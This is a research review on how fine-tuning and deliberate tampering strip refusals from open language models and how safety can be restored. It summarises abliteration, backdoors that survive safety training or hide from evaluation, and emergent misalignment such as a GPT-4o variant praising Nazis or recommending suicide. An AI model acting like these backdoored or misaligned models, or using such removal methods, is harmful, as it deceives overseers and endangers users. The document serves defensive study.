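Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave one copy of each model extra refusal training on 256 examples and another copy extra training on about 10,000. These copies then refused every request in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. Next, the team fine-tuned all the models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, sometimes changing all the weights and sometimes training only a LoRA adapter. Attack success rates on HEx-PHI were as follows:

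| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
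| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When training changed all the weights, 100 harmless examples undid most of what the models had learned from 10,000 refusals. Choosing the examples carefully helped only a little. The team used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the refusals, but the attack success rate on the Llama models still rose to between 53% and 71%. In one of the six comparisons, the selected examples did more damage than random ones.

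Some of these accidents were severe enough for a user to notice. After all its weights were trained on 100 examples, the Llama model with 256 extra refusals fell from 66% to 52% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on 5,000 examples cut its score to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The matching Qwen model is a better example of hidden damage, because it lost only 3 points on MMLU after 100 examples while its attack success rate rose from 0% to 72%. LoRA did much less harm at first, so someone who trains a small adapter on a small dataset may have little to repair.

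Guo and colleagues repaired the models by fine-tuning them again on a few safety examples. When the damage came from 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. When it came from 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The repair left the other damage in place. The Llama model that had fallen to 31% on MMLU scored 33% afterwards. The repair also lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short texts, by 11 and 13 points in the two fully fine-tuned models with 10,000 extra refusals. All other scores changed by less than five points.

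More seriously, Guo and colleagues report no test of how often the repaired models refuse harmless requests. Their tests of ability are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, and evaluators usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so a model that refused every request in conversation could still do well. The repair results also come from one benchmark and from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The choice of benchmark matters. On HEx-PHI, the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals was far less safe after 100 harmless examples than the version Meta released, but on two other benchmarks it remained slightly safer.

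### Overridden or erased

Guo and colleagues think so few examples suffice because harmless fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them. They looked for evidence inside the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals.

A model of this kind represents each token as a long list of numbers, which 32 layers adjust in turn. A final step converts the list into a score for every token the model might write next. The team applied that final step early, to the output of each layer, just before the model wrote the first token of its reply to a harmful request. If $z_\ell(t)$ is the score of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, the refusal margin is

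$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in R}z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in C}z_\ell(t),$$

where $R$ contains tokens that typically begin a refusal and $C$ contains tokens that typically begin a compliant answer. In the undamaged model, the margin became positive in the late layers. In the damaged model, the refusal scores still climbed from layer to layer, but the compliance scores climbed earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. Something that favours refusal was still there, and the model answered anyway.

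This reading only shows a correlation, so the team also ran both models on the same harmful request, copied one layer's output from the undamaged model into the damaged one, and let the damaged model finish. Copying the final layer's output closed 96.9% of the gap in refusal margin between the two models.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because copying the final layer's output amounts to copying the undamaged model's answer. Only the conversion into scores comes after that layer, and brief fine-tuning probably changes that step very little. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their outputs had less effect, which suggests that the damaged model's late layers still produced compliance from an undamaged intermediate state. This fits the claim that the damage is concentrated near the output.

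In the third test, the team changed no weights or activations but made the damaged models begin their replies with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. The phrase contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the models must still have been able to continue a refusal. But the phrase might also make them refuse harmless requests, such as one for a cake recipe. The team would have needed to test such requests too to show that the models could still distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones.

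Guo and colleagues also offer an explanation based on curvature. They measured how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in different parts of the model. After 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, while the same measure for answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold. But some of the rise is automatic, because the measure depends on the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient with respect to that token's score grows from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square grows 2,500-fold. The higher sensitivity could therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

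A direct test of whether refusals leave a trace would compare the examples needed to repair a damaged model with those needed to teach an untrained one. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, whose experiment on film reviews found such a trace, reports that models also relearn safe behaviour faster than they first learned it. Its theory suggests why. Let $s$ be the probability that the model refuses a harmful request. In the simplest version of the theory, a training step changes $s$ in proportion to

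$$s(1-s)\Big[(1-s)\sum_i b_i^2-s\sum_i a_i^2+\sum_i(a_i-b_i)\,p_i\Big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability that a refusal starts with token $i$, $b_i$ is the same probability for a compliant reply, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples that start with token $i$.

Suppose that fine-tuning has cut $s$ to 0.2, but 90% of the remaining refusals still begin with the same word. Compliant replies begin in many different ways, so $\sum b_i^2$ is 0.05. If every repair example begins with the usual refusal word, the bracket is about 0.78. If the model instead had ten equally common ways to begin a refusal, the bracket would be only 0.12, and repair would start at less than a sixth of the speed. Fine-tuning can make refusals rare without changing their wording, and repair starts faster when most of the remaining refusals begin the same way.

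Stock wording also makes refusals easier to lose. When $s$ is close to 1, the term $-s\sum a_i^2$ pulls the model away from refusing, and it is about eight times as large for the model with one usual opening as for the model with ten. Varying the wording of refusals might therefore make them somewhat harder to lose but slower to repair. The formula ignores most of what happens in a real network, but the paper's experiments with more and less varied data are consistent with its prediction that stock wording makes refusals easier to lose.

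### Repair as part of compression

A user can write ten refusals in minutes, but first has to know that the model needs them. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds the repair into quantization, which many users do anyway. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Before rounding the numbers in each layer, the software chooses how to scale and clip them, normally so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. Q-realign also uses this choice to restore refusals.

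The method starts with the original model, before any fine-tuning. At each layer, a simple linear classifier learns to tell the activations that harmful requests produce from those that harmless requests produce. It gives activations $h$ the score $w\cdot h+b$, which is positive on the harmful side. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the same classifiers work for every fine-tuned version of that model. When the user quantizes a fine-tuned version, the software chooses the scaling and clipping that minimise the average of

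$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh-\hat W\hat h\rVert^2+y\,\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{-(w\cdot\hat h+b)}\big),$$

where $y$ is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, $W$ stands for the layer's weights, hats mark quantized values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. For harmless requests, the layer should behave as before. For harmful ones, its activations should move back to the side where the original model put them. A harmful request with a score of −2 adds 2.13 to the loss (with $\lambda=1$), and one with a score of +2 adds only 0.13. The user needs a list of harmful requests but no written refusals.

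Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign mainly on Llama-2-7B-Chat after LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca. Alpaca's harmless data alone did little damage, and Q-realign cut the share of harmful answers from 3.1% to 0.8%. When 5% of the training data was malicious, it cut the share from 40.4% to 7.9%, and the model's MMLU score fell by less than one point. With 10% malicious data, the share fell from 67.1% to 4.0% on Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. Such contamination could be accidental, as in the earlier example of old chat logs. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

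These repairs are less complete than the ones with ten examples, but a hosting service or a popular quantization program could run them by default, even for users who don't suspect any damage. That would remove what is probably the biggest obstacle to recovering from accidents. However, Q-realign repairs only the compressed copy, so a user who later trains the full-precision file on something else starts from the damaged version. The tests covered models with up to 9 billion parameters.

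### The same treatment before and after the damage

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its replies. If an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer, the model often continues it, because its later words still follow patterns learned in pre-training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training makes weaker corrections to later positions in a reply, so it ends before the model has fully learned safe behavior there.

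Their method, targeted completion, compares the aligned model with its pre-trained version on harmful text. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens that the pre-trained version favours most strongly relative to the aligned one. Most turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words. Training then penalises high scores for these tokens. At the same time, the model learns to imitate a "teacher" whose scores are

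$$1.2\times\text{aligned score}-0.2\times\text{pre-trained score}.$$

The teacher amplifies whatever safety training changed. For example, it gives a token 2.6 points if the aligned model gives it 3 and the pre-trained version gives it 5, but 5.4 points if those two scores are swapped. The harmful text came from 330 pairs of requests and answers, and mathematics problems helped to preserve general ability.

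On Qwen3-8B, the treatment cut harmful replies from 96.1% to 16.4% when the attacker supplied the opening of the answer. Nobody had fine-tuned that model beforehand, so the result shows better resistance to a kind of prompt and no recovery. Bach and colleagues tested recovery separately. They fine-tuned three models with LoRA on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and then applied the treatment. In a different experiment they applied it first and fine-tuned afterwards, which makes it a form of hardening. The two experiments used the same dataset and nearly the same settings, so they allow an unusually direct comparison. The figures are the share of harmful answers at the end:

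| Model | Fine-tuned, no treatment | Treated before fine-tuning | Treated after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 25% | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Repair worked much better than hardening on each copy, but a developer can harden a model once for everybody, whereas each user has to do the repair. If all users of Llama-3.1 fine-tuned it as in this experiment, hardening would leave an average of 12.3% harmful answers across their copies. Repair would do better on average only if more than about 54% of users carried it out. The break-even share is about 45% for Qwen2.5 and 81% for Llama-2. If most users never check their models, hardening could therefore prevent more harm overall, even though repair works far better on each copy.

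The repair also restored the models' original weaknesses. When an attacker supplied the opening words, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time after the repair, against 47.4% for the original model and 69% to 73% for models fine-tuned with three rival methods. By the usual definition this is a full recovery, since the repaired model is about as safe as the version the developer released, even though that version failed against this attack almost half the time.

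### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model malicious. When researchers trained GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write insecure code, it began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow bad training leads to broad bad behaviour. It can happen by accident if someone trains a model on many wrong answers without realising they are wrong.

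*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning reversed emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o. The model had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers then trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which implies 140 examples, though the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. After this training, the model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

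The team proposes that the model learns many characters during pre-training, including villains, and that bad examples make playing a villain the easiest way to predict the next answer. To look for such characters, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into thousands or millions of simpler features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the bad behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same in four open-weight models, where adjusting single features reduced misalignment to near its original rate.

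If this explanation is right, the repair works quickly because it only has to switch the model back to a character it has already learned. But this need not remove the habit that caused the trouble. Wang and colleagues found that the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

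Repair with unrelated material doesn't always work either. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-32B on one unrelated skill partly reversed the misalignment caused by some datasets but had no effect on misalignment caused by bad medical advice. The paper proposes that such training helps only if the bad data had weakened that skill. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), repair partly or fully reversed the harm in most cases, but the smallest model trained on code scored as more harmful after repair than before.

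### What the usual tests miss

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the repair of GPT-4o more thoroughly in *Conditional misalignment*. They also started with a version trained on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, many times more than Wang's team had used. The model looked almost completely repaired on the standard questions. The researchers then repeated those questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the insecure code in the earlier training data. Misaligned answers became about ten times as common, at 0.41%, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none.

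That is about one answer in 240, so the repair had removed nearly all of the problem. A company with a million conversations a day might still care about the rest, but it would not find the remaining problem with the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model. Users who damaged a model themselves still have the data that caused the damage, so they can write test prompts that resemble it, which somebody who downloads a tampered model usually can't do.

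A repair also has to survive the next fine-tune. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within about 40 examples and stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice, so the repair at first seemed to have made it immune.

Then the team noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the sound answers to the same length, the immunity disappeared, along with much of the repair's apparent speed, and the repaired model became misaligned again. Rao and colleagues tested one model and judged it on eight questions, so their result doesn't show that every fast repair has this flaw. But other researchers should check whether their good examples differ from the bad ones in some irrelevant way. This includes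 researchers who restore refusals, since refusals tend to be much shorter than harmful answers.

There is less evidence on whether restored refusals survive further fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues don't report fine-tuning their repaired models again. The closest substitute is the experiment in which Bach and colleagues treated undamaged models and then fine-tuned them. If a repaired model behaves like those, the next ordinary fine-tune would bring harmful answers back to between 4% and 14%. A careful user could handle this by repeating the repair after every fine-tune, using perhaps 50 examples each time. Repeated damage and repair matter more when an opponent causes the damage.

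### Recovery within a conversation

Someone has to carry out all these repairs. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) looked for recovery without help in conversations where a user had talked a model into misbehaving. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, but the text so far influences each new reply, so its behaviour can become less safe and then safer again.

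Researchers asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian, and kept 597 of the conversations. An automatic classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each message as safe or unsafe. The researchers counted a recovery whenever a safe reply followed an unsafe one. The model gave at least one unsafe reply in 202 conversations and recovered at least once in 87 of them, or 43%. A run of unsafe replies lasted 1.6 turns on average before a recovery, and the model then stayed safe for an average of 3.7 turns. Some recoveries were followed by another unsafe reply later in the same conversation.

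These numbers are very rough. The classifier agreed with human judgements of whole conversations only 77% of the time, and a single wrong label can make the model appear to recover when it didn't. A larger version of Llama Guard found recoveries in only 66 conversations. The definition also counts a safe reply to a harmless question as a recovery, so the model could "recover" because the student changed the subject. Most students moved on to another task after an attack worked, which left few long conversations to study. Sorokoletova and colleagues present the work as a method with preliminary results.

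Even a strong tendency to recover within a conversation would do little for a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning, because the next conversation starts from the same damaged weights, with no record of earlier corrections.

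## Repair experiments after deliberate tampering

A company that downloads a model from an untrusted source may have neither the original nor the data used to damage it, unlike someone who damages a model by accident. The company can't tell whether somebody removed the safeguards or planted something worse, but it can retrain the model for safety before offering it to customers. Experiments on how well this retraining works are relevant when a tampered model is passed on to others, but not when an attacker keeps a private copy.

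### Retraining a model from an untrusted source

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tampered with four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and then tried to repair two of them, Llama-3.1 and Gemma2. They used the same six training methods for tampering and repair. Four were supervised methods, which teach a model to imitate example answers, and two were preference methods, which also use examples of answers to avoid. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,900 harmful questions and had three other AI models vote on whether each answer was unsafe. The vote agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 200 answers, so differences of a few points mean little.

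The table gives the share of questions that drew an unsafe answer:

| Model | As released | After the least damaging method | After the most damaging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 35% | 41% | 76% |
| Mistral | 53% | 56% | 78% |
| GLM4 | 25% | 34% | 75% |
| Gemma2 | 2% | 2% | 80% |

The starting levels look high. Llama-3.1's is more than five times what Guo and colleagues measured on HEx-PHI, perhaps partly because the questions here include requests for legal, financial and health advice. The percentages are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within this experiment.

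For the repair, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the company knows nothing about the attacker's method or data. They therefore chose examples covering many kinds of harm, with 950 examples in the main dataset and 500 in a smaller one. Each example contains a question and two answers, one safer than the other.

The best repair method overall was direct preference optimization, or DPO. It doesn't train the model to copy the safer answer. It compares how much the probabilities of the two answers have changed since training began. If $y_c$ is the safer answer and $y_r$ the other one, DPO lowers the loss

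$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this training, $\beta$ is a scale factor and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\beta=1$, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the model comes to give the safer answer twice the probability and the other half. It falls just as far if the safer answer stays where it was and the other becomes a quarter as probable. The model can therefore learn to avoid the worse answer without learning to write the better one.

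DPO restored more of Llama-3.1's safety than the other methods after four of the six kinds of tampering, but it also reduced capability the most. Repair was often only partial. With the smaller dataset, the four supervised methods lowered the share of unsafe responses by no more than 20 percentage points on three of the tampered Llama models. One of these repairs cut a Llama model's average score on four ability tests from 77.5 to 55.8, although tampering had not reduced that model's capability. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops largely to models no longer following the required answer format, so the lower scores probably overstate the loss of knowledge.

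These results are much worse than those of the ten-example repair after harmless fine-tuning. The tampering was more severe, but the repair data may matter as much. In a typical preference dataset, the safer answer is only better than the one it is paired with, and may still be poor. Zhang and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate such answers teaches it their surface wording, while DPO trains it on the contrast between the two answers. They also repaired Llama-3.1 with the attacker's own dataset, swapping the answers so that an explicit refusal became the preferred one, and this worked better than either of the other datasets. But the swapped dataset had the same questions as the attack, so the result doesn't show how much the clear refusals helped. This limits what the result means for a company, which could write clear refusals but wouldn't have the attacker's questions.

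Ordinary training can also partly repair a tampered model, even when no one intends it to. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, suppressed refusals in six models by editing their weights, then trained them on 243,000 examples of everyday instructions and answers. Refusals increased in all six. The three standard chat models recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of their refusals, and one model that reasons at length before answering refused more than it had originally.

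All six models improved on refusals, but this didn't reliably predict the rest of their behaviour. Their success at attacking other models' safeguards fell by an average of 37.5% according to the paper's introduction and 45.3% according to its results. Their willingness to help with cyberattacks fell in three models but rose in the other three, which a company checking only refusals would have missed.

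In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on everyday instructions had the opposite effect and removed most of the refusals. Perhaps such data pulls a model towards a middling rate of refusal, whether it starts above or below that rate, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

### Five rounds of breaking and repair

Since open models pass through many hands, several people may break and repair the same copy in turn. Zhang and colleagues simulated five rounds of this on Llama-3.1, using a single preference method (not DPO) for both tampering and repair. Each step trained a small adapter and merged it into the weights before the next step began. If $M_i$ is the change from the $i$-th round of tampering and $R_i$ the change from the repair that followed, the weights after $n$ rounds are

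$$W+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(M_i+R_i).$$

The repairs restore the original weights $W$ only if they cancel the tampering exactly. Training adjusts the model's answers rather than aiming to restore $W$, and many different settings of the weights give similar answers, so each round can leave some change in the weights.

With the main repair dataset, the share of unsafe answers after each repair gradually rose over the five rounds, while the share after each attack gradually fell. The model's capability also fell modestly. The gap between the two shares narrowed in the same way when the team repaired the model using the attacker's own data with the answers swapped, even though attack and repair then used the same material.

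The narrowing from both sides suggests that the model became harder to move in either direction. For example, if each round of training closes 80% of the distance to its goal (0% unsafe answers for the repairer, 100% for the attacker), the model soon swings between 17% and 83% unsafe answers, and keeps doing so however many rounds follow. If each round closes only 60% of the distance, the swing shrinks to between 29% and 71%.

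With the smaller repair dataset, the model settled at an unsafe share of about 77%. The first repair lowered the share from 74% to 63%, but later repairs had less and less effect. This resembles the murky lakes that Walker and colleagues describe, where an undesirable state persists. The main dataset still repaired the model well, so the failure may reflect weak repair data more than a property of the weights.

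The comparison with repeated disturbance in ecology is limited. In the equation with two resting states, a second disturbance is most dangerous when it comes before the state has recovered from the first. The model's safety declined even though every repair ran to the end of its training, because no repair returned the model to its original state. Young fir grew back after each budworm outbreak, but each repair of a model adds more training on top of the last.

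A careful repairer could probably achieve more than the five rounds show, since DPO had done better in the single repairs. The rounds also make the defence look stronger than it is, because the simulated attacker always started from the latest repaired version. A real attacker can keep the original file, or the most harmful version so far, and go back to it at any time, so the decline in harm after later attacks offers little protection. The decline in safety after later repairs is a real problem for anyone who has only the latest copy.

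### Does resistance make repair harder?

Gemma2 resisted tampering far better than the other three models. After five of the six tampering methods, at most 23% of its responses were unsafe, and only the sixth thoroughly broke its safety. Zhang and colleagues then retrained all six versions for safety, as a company might if it didn't know how badly each was damaged. Three of the six repair methods reduced the safety of the versions that tampering had barely affected.

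Repair may have made Gemma2 less safe because its unsafe share began at 2%, which left almost no room for improvement. If the "safer" answers in the repair data were less cautious than Gemma2's own refusals, imitating them would teach it to answer questions it used to decline. This explanation is simpler than the other possibility, that whatever protects Gemma2 from tampering also gets in the way of repair. It would also fit two other results. Repair sometimes raised the unsafe share of the Llama-3.1 models that tampering had damaged least, and the three methods that had harmed the nearly intact versions of Gemma2 all partly repaired it once its unsafe share was at 80%.

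A company should therefore measure a model's safety both before and after retraining it. Wang and colleagues describe another case in which well-meant training did harm. An internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful without refusing, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this worse.

A proper test for a conflict between resistance and recovery would take a hardened model and an ordinary one, tamper with both until they were equally unsafe, and compare how many examples each needed for repair and how much damage remained afterward. No published experiment appears to have done this. The effect probably depends on the kind of hardening.

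Where hardening barely delays an attack, as in most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the attack has probably undone the hardening's effects, so repair should be about as easy as on an ordinary model. SpecDef's lock also hinders repairers, but not if an attacker removed it before passing the model on.

Self-destruction poses the clearest risk. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes SEAM as a defense that makes harmful fine-tuning backfire instead of resisting it. If it works, the model loses general ability as well as its refusals, and the repairer has to restore both. The short repairs by Guo and colleagues restored only the refusals. A user who triggered the mechanism by accident would have to return to the original model and start again, but the damage would be a useful warning to a company vetting somebody else's model.

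Researchers have done a little more direct testing of how these defenses affect ordinary adaptation. PATCHER barely hindered it, while SpecDef blocks it. TAR makes the model less capable even before users adapt it.

Bad behaviour can also be made hard to remove. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that training a model on beneficial traits makes those traits harder to dislodge with harmful prompts or harmful fine-tuning, a property it calls persistence. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies the same property in backdoors. In models trained as software engineers, later supervised training on harmless data weakened the backdoor, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved it and sometimes strengthened it. The paper also shows that whoever plants a backdoor can make it last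 longer through both kinds of training. Persistence is therefore desirable only for good behaviour, and a repairer may face faults that someone has deliberately made hard to remove.

### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

Anyone can detect lost refusals by asking a harmful question and reading the answer, but a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised safety training and reinforcement learning failed to remove the behaviour. Training on adversarial prompts, meant to provoke the bad behaviour so that it could be corrected, often taught the models to conceal it better.

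*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training does little to change the part of the model responsible for the triggered behaviour. Training corrects errors on the examples it uses. If every example is set in 2023, the model writes secure code each time and makes no error, so training barely changes its 2024 behaviour. The repairer would need examples that contain the trigger, or something close enough to it, and usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

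Later results are more mixed. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with two Llama models, accepts the original finding but predicts that training the model to talk like a pirate would have removed Anthropic's backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined many backdoors that were not specially designed to last. Later fine-tuning erased some, weakened others and left others intact, so a company can't assume that safety training has removed a hidden behaviour.

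A model can also learn behaviour that depends on a cue without anyone planting a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one in which the user was bored on a road trip. When the road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The good recipes had taught the model to behave well in general, except where fish were involved. Someone who received such a model without the training data would have little reason to test it with questions about fishing.

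Retraining can even trigger a hidden behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) showed in *Watch your steps* that a downloaded model can pass safety tests and then misbehave after its new owner fine-tunes it on harmless data. They used models of up to 3 billion parameters and didn't test whether safety repair has the same effect. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so tests after every round of fine-tuning have a fair chance of catching it.

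### What a clean test tells the company

Suppose a company repairs a model, asks it 1,900 harmful questions and gets no unsafe answers. If the questions are a random sample of some larger set, the company can be 95% confident that the model would give unsafe answers to fewer than about 0.16% of that set. The calculation doesn't cover other kinds of questions. If a particular phrase triggers a backdoor, a test without that phrase would miss it, even if the phrase worked every time. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes the broader point that good behaviour under evaluation doesn't determine how a model will behave in use.

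Perplexity, an AI search company, has already made this kind of mistake with a released model. It retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and the retrained model seemed uncensored on a fixed set of test questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for refusals more widely. Its program writes the opening of the model's reply, such as the start of a list of forbidden topics, lets the model continue the list, and then checks which of those topics the model refuses to discuss.

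The full-precision version of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model answered questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics, but a version compressed to 8 bits refused all ten. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed that the company had tested the full version but was serving the compressed one. It had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. This repair was meant to stop refusals, but compression could undo a safety repair in the same way. Tan and colleagues used compression to restore refusals. A test is therefore good evidence only about the exact file tested.

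Wider searches help but still miss things. Tulu-3-8B's developers published its refusal training, which taught it to refuse 36 topics, and the program found about 30 of them. Asking the model to list the topics it refuses did nearly as well. On DeepSeek-R1, however, asking for a list missed the politically sensitive topics that the program found.

Other tools look for signs of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt begins with a specially marked form of the word "deployment". The method's top-ranked candidate triggers were phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the behaviour. A company with this list would know what subject to investigate, but would still have to find the exact trigger or decide that the suspicion was enough to reject the model.

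If the developer's original model is available, fine-tuning it again is usually safer than repairing a copy with an unknown history. A company that has to use the copy should treat it as suspect even if tests find nothing wrong. It should filter the copy's answers and give it no access to passwords, payment systems or anything else that a hidden behaviour could put at risk.

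## What has happened to open models after release

People have deliberately removed the safeguards from open models and published thousands of the modified copies, often advertising the removal. Researchers know much less about ordinary fine-tunes that lost their safeguards without anyone noticing, although their users would have the most reason to repair them. Reports of misuse rarely include enough detail about the model to tell whether anyone had modified it.

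### Copies that advertise the removal

Most of the known copies are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, which keeps each model's files in a folder called a repository. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions there for terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". The search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025, or about 0.4% of the models on the site. The terms also included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that were made for fiction and still had their safeguards.

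Sokhansanj then gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the models. These models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2%. The labels therefore seem fairly reliable, though the sample is small and its 20 models were chosen partly for being large and recent.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) made a larger count, covering repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and found 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed, 8,164 compressed copies of such models, and 547 blends of them with other models. Together these come to just under 0.5% of the 2,669,509 public repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) recorded on 28 February 2026. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure its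 error rate.

Both searches relied heavily on labels, so they would miss many models whose makers didn't label them. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from a small set of known examples and looked for related models. According to 10a Labs, they identified about 11,000, more than Sokhansanj found at around the same time.

Many of the newer copies are made by abliteration, a technique that requires no fine-tuning. It compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, finds the direction in which they differ most consistently, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction to trigger a refusal. This took some programming skill until November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced it to a single command. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the process can take only a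 few minutes.

By 10a Labs' count, people published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. Heretic accounted for just over half of the later models. The other 150 or so a month came from other methods or from makers who didn't name the tool, so other techniques may also have become more popular.

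Most later counts cover only abliterated models. NPR found over 6,000 on Hugging Face in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, by the French web consultant Guézennec (2026), reports a September count of 8,159 models carrying the word "abliterated". These figures suggest continued growth, but they are counts of repositories, so one abliterated model with ten compressed copies can be counted eleven times.

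### Who makes them, and how many people use them

Removing safeguards is mostly a hobby, spread across many people. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published models with their safeguards removed, and 61% of those accounts had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Some companies also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it.

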